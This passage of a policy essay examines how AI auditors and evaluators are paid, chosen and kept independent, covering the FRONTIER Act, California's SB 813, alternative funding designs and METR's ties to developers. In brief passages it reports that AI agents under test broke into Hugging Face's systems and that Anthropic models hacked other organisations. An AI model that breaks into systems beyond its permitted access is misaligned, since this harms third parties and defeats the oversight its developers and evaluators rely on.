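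The part of the bill on IVOs has no payment rule of its own. An IVO must certify that it is free from conflicts of interest "as defined by regulations", but nobody has written those regulations. The simpler audit therefore has firmer payment rules than the IVO assessment, which calls for more judgement. The Under Secretary could apply the audit's payment rule to IVOs, but the bill doesn't require it.

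Even the firmer rules have gaps. The bill doesn't define "financial interest". A shareholding clearly counts, and an ordinary fee can't, because the next sentence of the bill allows fees. But the wording covers only what the developer and the auditor own in each other. It doesn't obviously cover a venture fund with stakes in both, or an auditor's employee who kept shares in the developer from an old job. In the earlier example, Tolland could not own part of Brackwater, but Ines Parr might be able to keep her $300,000 of Brackwater stock and still lead the audit, though the audit report would have to disclose her conflict.

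### After a bad report

A developer has 14 days to tell its IVO how it will respond to the recommended corrections. The IVO then has seven days to give its opinion on whether the response is adequate, and the developer must pass that opinion to the Under Secretary. A developer that responds on time but rejects the corrections breaks no explicit rule in this part of the bill, although the regulations could make some corrections compulsory.

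An IVO that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer it to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary, whose department also promotes American industry, then decides whether to suspend or restrict the model. The Secretary must consult the Under Secretary but doesn't need her agreement. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Lori Trahan's office, a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a fresh finding.

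Miranda Bogen, who once led responsible-AI strategy at Meta and is now at the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil-liberties nonprofit, has warned that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools" (Broadband Breakfast, *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior*, 2026). The emergency order is one such tool, and a strong one, but it applies only to imminent catastrophes. For a serious weakness that isn't yet an emergency, the bill relies mostly on publicity, by requiring the developer to publish a summary and a redacted copy of each report.

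### What the Commerce Department would decide

Section 3(c) gives the Under Secretary 180 days to write the licensing rules. The rules must include conflict-of-interest requirements, reports on where IVOs get their money, and "self-audit requirements" for IVO staff and leaders. The Under Secretary must find that an applicant "has demonstrated its independence from the artificial intelligence industry" before licensing it, and must revoke the licence if a material change compromises that independence.

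Independence from the whole industry is a stricter standard than independence from one client and, taken literally, would exclude any organisation that depends on developers' fees. But the bill also requires developers to retain IVOs, and someone has to pay for the work. The Under Secretary would have to decide how much industry money an IVO could take and still count as independent.

The Under Secretary might limit the share of income that an IVO may draw from one developer. Under a 10 percent cap, an IVO paid only by developers would need at least ten of them as clients, and there may never be ten very large developers. With fewer, an organisation that only tests AI systems would exceed the cap unless it had other income, while an international accounting firm with thousands of ordinary clients would meet it easily. The Under Secretary would need a separate rule for any tax advice or consulting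 that the accounting firm sold to a developer it also tested.

The bill also leaves open whether an IVO's staff may own developers' shares, how soon they may test a former employer's models, and whether free computing power counts as industry money. A self-audit, in which the organisation checks its own people, costs little but depends on the honesty of the organisation whose independence is in question.

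If the bill passed, lobbying on these points would move from Congress to the Commerce Department, which would have to publish draft rules for public comment. Consistent with Olson's theory, the developers, the IVOs and a few nonprofits would have the most reason to write detailed comments. They could also try to influence whom the Secretary appoints as Under Secretary and who sits on the expert panels that advise on granting and revoking licences. The accounting firms fought the SEC's consulting rule at the rulemaking stage in 2000.

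The Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, would report every year on how many IVOs exist, whether they can meet demand and how independent they are. It could recommend changes but not make them. Its first report would be due a year after the bill became law. By then, probably no IVO would have finished an assessment, because developers would have up to a year to hire one after the first suitable IVO got its licence.

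Under that timetable, no developer has to undergo an assessment until the Under Secretary licenses an organisation with capacity to take on work. A very strict conflict rule could therefore postpone the whole system. Someone who wanted assessments to start quickly might accept a looser rule for the first few years, and a developer that wanted to avoid them might have reason to support a strict one.

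### The rewrite after the election

In September, Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and perhaps a floor vote in December (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). After the Democrats won both chambers, Trahan began to rewrite the bill. On 19 November she offered a new summary and promised the full text later (Targeted News Service). Lau and colleagues relay a Politico report that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and that Trahan might go ahead without him. The new version would add audit requirements for AI systems that help build their successors.

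The largest reported change concerns state laws. The July text would have barred states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers for transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting. Trahan's office named the California, New York and Illinois laws among those the July text targeted. Under the new summary, state laws that are more protective would stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), which noted on 29 November that the full text had not been released.

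Under the July text, a state probably could not have banned developers from paying their own auditors, because the ban would be a new obligation about outside auditing. The revised version would allow such a ban if the courts agreed that it was more protective than federal law. Developers that defeated a ban in Washington might then have to fight it in the states as well.

Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, said on 1 December that his colleagues were considering whether to make audits compulsory and how to prevent conflicts of interest when companies choose and pay the auditor. He thought the public strongly supported compulsory audits, but legislators didn't want to expand government (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). That preference makes having developers pay the auditor attractive, because the state doesn't have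 to collect or distribute any money. Fiefia was not confident that Congress would pass a comprehensive law within a year.

### How SB 813 passed without its liability shield

California's SB 813 became law without a provision that would have protected developers from lawsuits if they met the standards of an accredited private body. Governor Newsom signed it on 9 September, after the state senate had accepted the last amendments by 37 votes to none. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the final text, and both it and CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) give the signing date. The Institute for Law & AI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, which describes the bill with the protection included, says instead that it failed in that session.

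Under the final text, if someone sues a developer over harm caused by its model, an audit of the model is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case, so the court can consider the audit and still find the developer liable. Failing to meet a standard doesn't by itself make the developer liable either. An audit from a respected auditor might help a developer in court, which gives it some reason to avoid an auditor known for leniency, though the other side's lawyers would still have good reason to ask who paid for the audit.

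Hiring an IVO is voluntary under the law. The state's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to write the criteria for designating IVOs. An earlier version of the bill would have created a separate state commission. In January 2026, the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) listed that commission and named Fathom as the bill's source, the group that proposed it. A later California Assembly analysis still included the commission, but the signed text leaves the work to the existing agency.

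The law sets more explicit financial rules for IVOs than the FRONTIER Act does. An IVO may accept payment from the company it assesses "at reasonable market rates", but the payment may not depend on the result. It must be independent of that company in its operations and management, and it must report changes in its funding each year. However, the law does not flatly ban shareholdings, and it again leaves the details to an agency. The agency must set up working groups to advise on its criteria. These must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, so developers will have a formal role in writing the standards for their own examiners.

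Newsom signed a companion bill, AB 1405, on the same day. It creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive. The office of Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, called it the first such law in the nation. But the Institute for Law & AI reports that Connecticut had enacted a pilot scheme that spring, under which the state may approve up to five IVOs. As under SB 813, certification would help a company in court without fully protecting it.

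### The case for letting developers pay

These laws draw on the work of Gillian Hadfield, Dean Ball and Fathom, the nonprofit behind SB 813. Hadfield proposed "regulatory markets", in which developers must buy oversight from private regulators that the government licenses. Ball argued for a version he called "private governance" and compared to bank supervision. Fathom turned Ball's proposal into model legislation.

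Supporters of independent verification organizations (IVOs) argue that legislators understand AI less well than AI labs do, and that any fixed rule will soon be out of date. They say private verifiers are closer to the technology, can change their methods without waiting for a new law, and should improve because they must compete for work. In *What They’re Saying*, a collection of endorsements from Lori Trahan's office published in July, Fathom's Andrew Freedman praised a "competitive market of independent verifiers who are accountable for real-world outcomes". Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, said that IVOs make oversight adaptive in a way that static rules could not.

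Speed and expertise are good reasons to use private auditors, but much weaker reasons to let developers choose and pay them, because private auditors keep their skill and flexibility when a public body assigns the work and a common fund pays for it. Competition is not a decisive argument for developer choice either, because auditors would compete to satisfy developers, and the public would benefit only to the extent that developers want strict audits.

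A better argument for having developers pay their auditors directly is that the money doesn't depend on a yearly vote in Congress, as CAISI's does. Fees can also rise with the difficulty of the work and pay for salaries above the civil-service limit. A pooled levy would have most of these advantages too, but a government would have to set it up, while developers can sign contracts with auditors now.

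Developers may also be better at choosing auditors. In a new field, nobody has a reliable ranking of auditors, and a lottery would send as much work to the worst as to the best. A developer knows which auditor understands its systems and can be trusted with its secrets. It can also replace an incompetent auditor quickly, but it can do the same to a strict one, and outsiders may not be able to tell which it has done. A regulator could reduce this problem by requiring the developer to explain every dismissal and letting the auditor reply.

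### Would the threat of losing a licence keep auditors honest?

Freedman's phrase about accountability matches a rule in the FRONTIER Act. The Under Secretary must revoke an IVO's licence if a model it verified turns out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the IVO had identified the problem and recommended an adequate correction, and the developer failed to act. This gives auditors a reason to report problems honestly, since leniency puts their whole business at risk.

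How well this works depends on the chance of discovery. Suppose Tolland now has a licence and expects to earn $100 million from it over the coming years, including $25 million from Brackwater. If Tolland writes a harsh report, it will lose Brackwater as a client and earn $75 million. If it writes a lenient one, it will keep Brackwater but have a probability *p* of being discovered and losing the full $100 million. Its expected earnings from leniency are therefore $100 million × (1 − *p*), which is more than $75 million whenever *p* is below 25 percent.

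For an auditor that cared only about money, losing the licence would be far too weak a threat if leniency came to light only through a catastrophe and the chance of one were 1 percent. Each additional check strengthens the threat by making leniency more likely to be found. The bill lets the Under Secretary order a new assessment at any time to "reproduce or validate" findings, and its wording seems to allow her to order it directly from another licensed IVO. This is the nearest the bill comes to assigning auditors. The bill doesn't specify who would pay for a second assessment, and without a budget for them she might seldom order one.

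The bill also bars lawsuits against an IVO over a catastrophe involving a model it assessed, unless the IVO's wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. Without this immunity, a small group of AI auditors might refuse to cooperate, as the rating agencies did in 2010. But the immunity leaves revocation as the main penalty for a careless assessment.

### Pooled fees, assigned auditors and compulsory insurance

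An opinion piece in Accounting Today argues that the FRONTIER Act's auditors should be much more independent. It proposes paying them from pooled assessments on the industry, so that no auditor's income depends on a single company. It also proposes limiting moves between auditors and developers, and protecting auditors from dismissal by anyone with a stake in a favourable result. Anthropic has reportedly endorsed pooled funding too.

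The bill already imposes a small levy on large developers, who must register with the Under Secretary and pay fees that cover the cost of registration. Congress could fund assessments the same way, dividing the cost among developers by revenue or computing power. Developers would object to paying for each other's testing. If one company's models needed twice as much testing, a levy based on revenue would make its competitors pay part of the cost, so the formula might also need to account for how much testing each company's models require.

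Pooling fees does not settle who chooses the auditor. Assigning auditors at random would take the choice away from developers, and it was part of the reform that reduced false reports in Gujarat. But auditors there measured emissions from factory chimneys, while an AI developer may need an auditor who knows about both biological weapons and network security. A public body could list the auditors qualified for each job and then draw one at random.

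Developers could reasonably ask for a veto over an auditor with poor security. Unlimited vetoes would let them pick their auditor by elimination. Limiting them to one veto per assessment would prevent this, as long as several auditors remained. The FRONTIER Act already lets developers impose reasonable security measures on IVOs, which would protect them no matter who chose the auditor.

The Institute for Law & AI prefers compulsory liability insurance. An insurer that misses a danger has to pay for the damage, whereas an independent verification organisation may lose its licence. Suppose a developer must carry $1 billion of cover and its models have a 1 percent chance each year of causing a claim for the full amount, so the insurer's expected loss is $10 million a year. If the insurer charged only $2 million to please the developer, it would lose $8 million a year on average. It therefore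 has a financial reason to examine the models properly, charge more for dangerous ones and perhaps refuse to cover them.

Insurance is an unusual answer to the developer-pays problem because it works even though the developer chooses and pays the insurer. But the insurer cares only about the losses it covers. If a disaster could cause $100 billion of damage, an insurer covering $1 billion has no financial reason to worry about the other $99 billion. Insurers also set prices from past claims, and there are few for AI disasters. Insurance therefore suits frequent, moderate harms better than the rare, enormous ones that frontier laws mainly address.

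If a government office did the testing, developers would no longer pay or choose their auditors, but the office could face the same problems with money, staff and political pressure that CAISI has had. As a compromise, private auditors could do most of the testing and a public office could repeat a sample of it. In the calculation above, Tolland would earn more by reporting honestly if the repeat tests had more than a one-in-four chance of catching a lenient report.

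### A self-regulatory body and a White House pledge

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a body modelled on FINRA, the self-regulatory organisation for American brokers. Brokers must join FINRA and pay its fees, and they cannot choose a more lenient examiner. FINRA writes rules for them, examines them and can fine or expel them. The SEC supervises FINRA and approves its rules.

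An AI body modeled on FINRA would solve the problem of companies choosing their own auditors and most of the problem of companies paying them. But the industry as a whole would then be paying for its own regulator. FINRA has thousands of member firms, and no single broker contributes enough to dominate it. A body for frontier developers might have fewer than ten members, with two or three providing most of its budget. If those companies threatened to withdraw support, the body could survive only if the law made membership and fees compulsory. The accounting profession's old Public Oversight Board was vulnerable in the same way.

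Under the White House pledge of September, a company that signs can drop its outside auditor at any time. The pledge creates no outside body that could assign an auditor or keep one in place against the company's wishes.

| Design | Who pays | Who chooses the examiner | Who sets the tests | Who can act on a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, annual audit | Developer, never by result | Developer | Auditor checks the developer's own framework | Federal and participating state attorneys general |
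| FRONTIER Act, licensed assessment | Developer | Developer, from a list of licence-holders | IVO, under a plan the Under Secretary approves | Secretary of Commerce, if the danger is imminent |
| SB 813 | Developer, never by result | Developer | IVO, under state criteria | Nobody directly; a court may consider the audit |
| FINRA's model | All members | The body | The body, with government approval | The body, by fines or expulsion |
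| Pooled fees with assignment | All developers | A public body | Depends on the law | Depends on the law |
| Compulsory insurance | Developer, through its premium | Insurer, which the developer chooses | Insurer | Insurer, by raising the price or refusing cover |

### Who is on record against separation

OpenAI backs the FRONTIER Act, and Broadband Breakfast reports that Anthropic and Microsoft have suggested similar ideas for outside assessment. Representative Sam Liccardo, a Democrat from Silicon Valley, told Saxena's readers in September that third-party auditing already had support from both large developers and safety advocates. They agree on having an audit, but the July bill lets developers choose the auditor, so support for the bill doesn't show whether a company would accept an auditor chosen by the government.

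The industry's recorded objections do not oppose any specific rule about auditors' fees, shareholdings or past employment. Matt Schruers heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group that wants one national standard. He said at the December event that legislators should first define what an audit would measure, and suggested using international standards. TechNet had attacked the Illinois audit as subjective. Fathom and the Foundation for American Innovation have praised a bill that lets developers choose the auditor, but that praise is not a recorded objection to a stricter rule.

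One likely reason for the silence is that few bills have contained a separation rule strict enough to be worth opposing. The FRONTIER Act's two explicit rules, which bar a company from owning its auditor or paying it by result, would be easy for developers to follow. Rules that could burden them more, such as a cap on an auditor's income from one client or a long cooling-off period, have not yet been drafted. Some developers would probably resist those, because a company loses influence when it can't choose its auditor. This is an inference from their interests, and Anthropic's reported support for pooled funding is some evidence that it doesn't apply to every developer.

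Critics who want more separation have spoken more plainly, though they don't necessarily oppose the bill. The Institute for Law & AI published the essay against letting developers hire their own auditors, but Charlie Bullock, a senior researcher there, called the FRONTIER Act "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced", though he noted flaws. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which works on outside auditing, called the bill the strongest federal proposal so far, but wanted clearer audit provisions and wanted state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements were ready. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, titled its response *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026).

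## AI, 2026: the ties of evaluators and AI safety organisations

A ban on taking fees from developers would change little for METR, which already refuses them. Its ties to the industry are less direct. Some funders of AI safety work own shares in developers, and many people who do the work have friends or former colleagues at these companies. METR also needs the developers' goodwill, because nobody else can show it an unreleased model. These ties became a political issue in September 2026, when Anthropic brought METR in to investigate its models.

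### Dan Hendrycks's shares in Gray Swan

An earlier dispute concerned Dan Hendrycks's shares in Gray Swan, a company he co-founded that sold tools to assess the risks of AI systems. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit whose political arm co-sponsored SB 1047. Gray Swan launched in July 2024, while the bill was before the legislature. Critics pointed out that the bill's audit requirement could bring Gray Swan customers, so Hendrycks stood to gain from a law he was promoting.

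Hendrycks gave up his stake that summer and challenged the venture capitalists who opposed the bill to do the same. Divestiture ended his financial conflict, but it couldn't show whether the shares had ever influenced him. Investors in AI companies had far more money at stake in the bill than he did. But nobody expects a venture fund to be disinterested, whereas a safety nonprofit is persuasive partly because it seems to have no financial interest. His critics accused him of making a moral case for a bill he stood to profit from, which in Yandle's terms made him both Baptist and bootlegger.

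### What METR accepts and refuses

METR gets most of its funding from donations. Its supporters include the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, people at the trading firm Jane Street and the UK AI Security Institute. The European AI Office pays it a smaller sum for technical advice. METR refuses donations from frontier AI companies and also from their employees, which goes further than the FRONTIER Act's explicit rules. But it accepts free use of the companies' models, both for evaluations and for its own research and engineering. It could perhaps use donations to pay for the models that are on sale, but it can't buy access to those that aren't.

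METR had very little power in its first tests. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* says that nobody should consider METR to have "audited" GPT-4 or Claude. METR did that work under non-disclosure agreements, without enough access for a proper evaluation or the right to publish its findings. There was also no formal expectation that the results would affect a release.

In May 2026 METR published a review of a risk report that Anthropic had written in February, and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how people used its model. METR thought the sample was too small and the questions too coarse to reveal much about the overall level of risk, and its own earlier research had found that people answer such surveys unreliably. Anthropic invited METR back four months later, so METR evidently didn't lose its access over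 the criticism. One harsh review doesn't prove that METR is always so frank, but it is evidence against the claim that the organisation exists to reassure the public about Anthropic.

Outsiders can't check all of METR's ties. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of secrecy, from public to restricted even within the organisation. The policy covers funding and relationships with laboratories as well as technical secrets.

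### Two inquiries and an offer

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research investigate. The researchers had planned to spend two days at OpenAI but needed six, spread over three visits. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, they received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the researchers had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they called significantly worse than a human researcher's.

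In September METR began a second inquiry, at Anthropic, into four incidents in which the company's models had hacked into other organisations' systems. The agreement was for eight weeks. On 12 September Dario Amodei offered a more lasting arrangement, in which Anthropic would take in embedded evaluators. These are outsiders who work inside a company with access like an employee's, check its safety practices and report incidents. He urged his competitors to do the same, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would.

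Within days, Blaze Media's *Anthropic entrusts its AI oversight to globalist cronies* (2026) argued that METR's links to effective altruism made it unfit to judge Anthropic. Curi's *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (2026) reported that some White House officials and AI executives also thought the existing evaluation groups were too close to the leading companies.

### Which of the charges show a financial conflict?

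Kevin Bass, who writes a Substack newsletter, made the most serious charge, in a post on X with nearly 5 million views. He claimed that METR ultimately depends on money from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook whose foundation, Good Ventures, holds shares in Anthropic. The money supposedly reaches METR through Good Ventures and Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted* relayed the claim without checking it.

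The donated stake could be large enough to matter. Protos cites a Forbes estimate that it was at most 0.8 percent of Anthropic, which would be worth about $7.7 billion at the company's May 2026 valuation. If a damning report lowered Anthropic's value by one percent, a donor with a stake of that size would lose about $77 million, more than the $71 million in new funding commitments METR had announced for the previous six months.

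It is much less clear that METR depends on this donor. Its list of supporters includes neither Coefficient Giving nor Good Ventures, although the list is incomplete and includes pooled funds whose contributors METR doesn't identify. Open Philanthropy recommended about $1.5 million in grants in 2022 to the Alignment Research Center, METR's parent at the time, but that is weak evidence that METR depends on the donor today. Moskovitz replied that the shares belong entirely to his foundation and bring him no personal benefit. That answers a charge of enriching himself, but a foundation can also care what its assets are worth. Bass therefore describes a possible financial conflict, but METR's dependence on the donor remains unproven. METR could settle the matter by publishing how much of its income comes from donors who hold shares in AI developers.

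Another charge was that one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, who joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in September. A METR spokesperson told Curi that Christiano joined after the investigation had ended. The timing partly answers the charge, but federal ethics law treats officials as conflicted from the moment they start negotiating for a job, and Curi doesn't report when Christiano's talks with OpenAI began. The tie is also more of a problem now than it was in the summer, because METR agreed in November to assess OpenAI again. Anyone with a spouse on the foundation's board has a close family interest in the result and possibly a financial one. Recusal would be an easy remedy, since METR lists about 25 technical staff.

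Critics also pointed to Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Coefficient Giving and now works at Anthropic. He is married to Anthropic's co-founder Daniela Amodei and, AFP reports, once shared a home with her brother Dario. Karnofsky would have an obvious conflict of interest if he helped decide on grants to an organisation that assesses Anthropic. His marriage gives METR a conflict only if METR relies on Coefficient Giving's money. Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* acknowledges that many of its staff have close ties to organisations that benefit from its grants, and that these ties provide useful context as well as conflicts of interest.

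People also move between the funders, the evaluators and the companies. An Anthropic employee recently left for METR. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) describes leaving a job he had held since 2019 and joining Anthropic to help design the character of its Claude models. He lists reports by Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, among his old team's achievements. Former colleagues may go easy on each other, but a career move creates a financial conflict only if the person keeps shares or hopes to go back. There is too little evidence to say whether the employee who joined METR kept any Anthropic shares.

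METR has disclosed that it works in Constellation, a building that also houses some AI lab staff, and that people on one of its evaluations had close personal relationships with employees of AI companies. Close relationships can bias a tester, and a rule could reasonably keep testers off their friends' projects, but people who merely share a building are only acquaintances.

The remaining charges concern beliefs. Blaze Media notes that METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, was close to effective altruism as a student and that several of her staff came from Oxford, where the movement has long been strong. Dario Amodei says he is not part of it. A shared outlook can distort judgement, but this one probably makes evaluators less lenient, because effective altruists tend to worry more than most people about AI catastrophes. An employer can reduce this kind of bias by appointing testers who disagree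 with one another. Disqualifying people for belonging to the movement would raise the same problem as the EPA's ban on grant-holders, which largely determined whose views its committees would hear.

### Who decides what an evaluator may publish?

In his September essay, Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over publication as late as 5 October because they feared losing trade secrets. Anthropic said this account didn't accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't asking to approve the full text of reports.

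The companies also discussed having their own employees watch the evaluators at work, and barring an evaluator embedded at one laboratory from simultaneously working at another. The second idea is also a conflict-of-interest rule, but it would protect the companies from each other more than it would protect the public from lenient testing. It would also reduce the supply of testers in an already small field.

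On 15 October Anthropic gave six METR employees desks, company laptops and access to internal systems, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. They can publish without approval. Anthropic may ask METR to redact a few defined categories of material, such as customer data, and METR can tell readers what kind of material it removed and whether it agreed with the redactions. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes three tiers of evaluators, with METR alone at the top.

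OpenAI's arrangements, which it announced on 16 November, are narrower. It chose three evaluators (METR, Apollo Research and Transluce) and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models.

| Evaluator and developer | What the evaluator gets | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Access close to an employee's, for six people | Its own reports, with limited redactions |
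| SecureBio at Anthropic | Narrow reviews | Results, if Anthropic gives permission |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Four months with selected models, data and staff, for six people | Two reports, with redactions that OpenAI may request |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks with models, documents and staff that OpenAI has approved | Nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Work on monitoring and debugging training runs | Some findings, though it works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

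Under its agreement, Apollo can't publish what an OpenAI employee tells it unless Apollo can establish it independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so, which would tell readers that something was missing but not what it was.

METR's assessment at OpenAI covers a single large training run, which OpenAI acknowledged was less than METR had proposed. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomed the agreements but argued that they broke Altman's promise. The evaluators can't read OpenAI's internal messages, and none of them will check whether the company follows its own safety commitments. He also cited a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. An offer that large could compromise an evaluator more than any fee, although Goodfire reportedly turned it down.

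Employees may hesitate to talk to evaluators. In October OpenAI fired three staff members for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed Balesni's account. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. If he is right, evaluators' formal access to companies will be less useful than it appears.

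### What evaluators and safety groups ask for

METR says it reduces conflicts of interest where possible and discloses the rest in its reports. It told NPR that in doing so it balances "required skills and potential bias". In effect, METR applies strict separation to money and judges case by case about people. On fees, by contrast, Apollo Research argues in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) that evaluators should be fairly paid and that the field should model itself on larger, established industries. In accounting and credit rating, the company being examined usually pays, so Apollo might oppose a ban on developers' fees, but this is an inference.

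The AI Evaluator Forum is an industry group chaired by Conrad Stosz of Transluce. Several evaluation organisations have voluntarily adopted the AEF-1 standard, which sets minimum conditions for an evaluation and includes questions about conflicts of interest. SecureBio used the standard when disclosing how little time it had been given with Astra. Because the standard relies on disclosure, an evaluator can work on poor terms and still meet it if it discloses them.

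In September, more than 200 researchers and evaluators signed an open letter asking for stronger conditions. They included Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, and a former OpenAI whistleblower. They wanted evaluators to have full editorial control and protection from retaliation, and to meaningfully disclose and mitigate their conflicts of interest. They also wanted each company to give several evaluation groups the same access as its own safety staff, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*. A lenient report would then stand out against the others, a safeguard that doesn't require evaluators to be free of ties.

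The letter also argued that an embedded evaluator should have no other significant business with the company it assesses, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports. Accenture, the first embedded evaluator Anthropic named, would fail this test because the two companies already run a joint business group. Anthropic also pays Accenture directly for its evaluation work. The choice is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's own criteria, under which evaluators should neither hold shares in the developer nor receive funding from it, as Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* reports.

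Nat Purser, AVERI's US policy director, told the Associated Press in December that the organisation supports compulsory audits for all frontier developers. Miles Brundage, who founded and heads AVERI, used to work at OpenAI. His paper on frontier auditing proposed a two-way cooling-off period, which would limit a kind of tie he has had himself.

None of these statements opposes separation outright. Apollo's support for paying evaluators and METR's flexibility about personal ties come closest, but both are compatible with a good deal of separation. The idea that safety organisations will fight strict rules is a prediction based on their interests. There is too little evidence to rule out opposition elsewhere in the field, but the researchers' letter shows that many evaluators wanted stronger rules on at least some ties.

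### The case for accepting ties, and the pressure to soften findings

The best argument against strict exclusion is that it could replace one set of conflicts of interest with a worse one. If a rule barred anyone with a former colleague or close friend at a developer, METR would lose much of its staff. Its work might go to a large consulting firm with few friends at Anthropic but hundreds of millions of dollars in business to protect. METR's review in May shows that an evaluator with many personal ties can still reject a developer's reasoning in public.

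Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy & Technology warns that when an assessment exists only to satisfy the law, companies tend to do the minimum, and evaluators find it harder to persuade them to make deeper changes. A trusted evaluator may learn more and achieve more. But that trust doesn't require a developer to choose its evaluator, and O'Shaughnessy was describing the limits of compulsory assessment in general, not defending conflicts of interest.

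Evaluators themselves have provided the best evidence for separation. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the California legislator behind the state's registry of AI auditors, said evaluators had told her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in." She didn't name them, and her account is second-hand. But Rif Saurous of METR similarly told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors were under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories.

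METR and Redwood said they had changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their Hugging Face report in response to OpenAI's comments, though they removed nothing else important to their conclusions. They also said that the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents had influenced their judgement in drafting and redacting it. Their concern was partly for the public, which might know less if a frank report ended all such inquiries, but a developer's likely reaction still affected what readers saw.

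As with CAISI's testers, this pressure comes from the need for access, so barring shareholders or former employees from testing wouldn't remove it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and that only a law requiring evaluations and setting how extensive they must be would change this. The case for separation is therefore stronger on who grants access and who chooses the evaluator than on whom the evaluator used to work with.

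### What California's expert group recommended

In an order on 18 September, Governor Newsom asked for recommendations on these questions by 16 November. They could form the basis of a special legislative session, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). TheWrap's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Executive Order to Rein in AI* reports that one proposal would have made each frontier company host a designated independent verification organisation on site for regular audits.

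The four experts whose report he released in November were Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson, Rob Reich and Jason Goldman. Hadfield had come up with the idea of licensed private regulators, and Reich had advised the US AI Safety Institute. These are reasons to expect a certain outlook from the group, but neither is a financial conflict.

The group recommended that the state license auditors and revoke the licence of any that failed to stay independent or technically competent. It also advised California to consider having officials assign evaluations to auditors instead of letting companies hire their own, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. This would require more separation than any existing state law.

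Neither CalMatters nor the governor's announcement, which Random Lengths News published, lists on-site embedding among the recommendations. But the group wants auditors to test models throughout development, which they could hardly do in a few short visits, so the proposal implies continuing access even if it doesn't require auditors to work on site.

The group's funding plan is less strict. The group proposed a surcharge on the fees that AI companies pay auditors, to help fund a public computing service called CalCompute. Developers would therefore still pay their auditors, even if the state chose them. Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, Tino Cuéllar, said the company was encouraged by the report's attention to independent evaluation, but didn't say whether it would accept an auditor assigned by the state. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised quick action on incident reporting and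 shutdown powers, and his statement, as CalMatters quotes it, didn't mention auditors. Legislators could introduce bills from 7 December.
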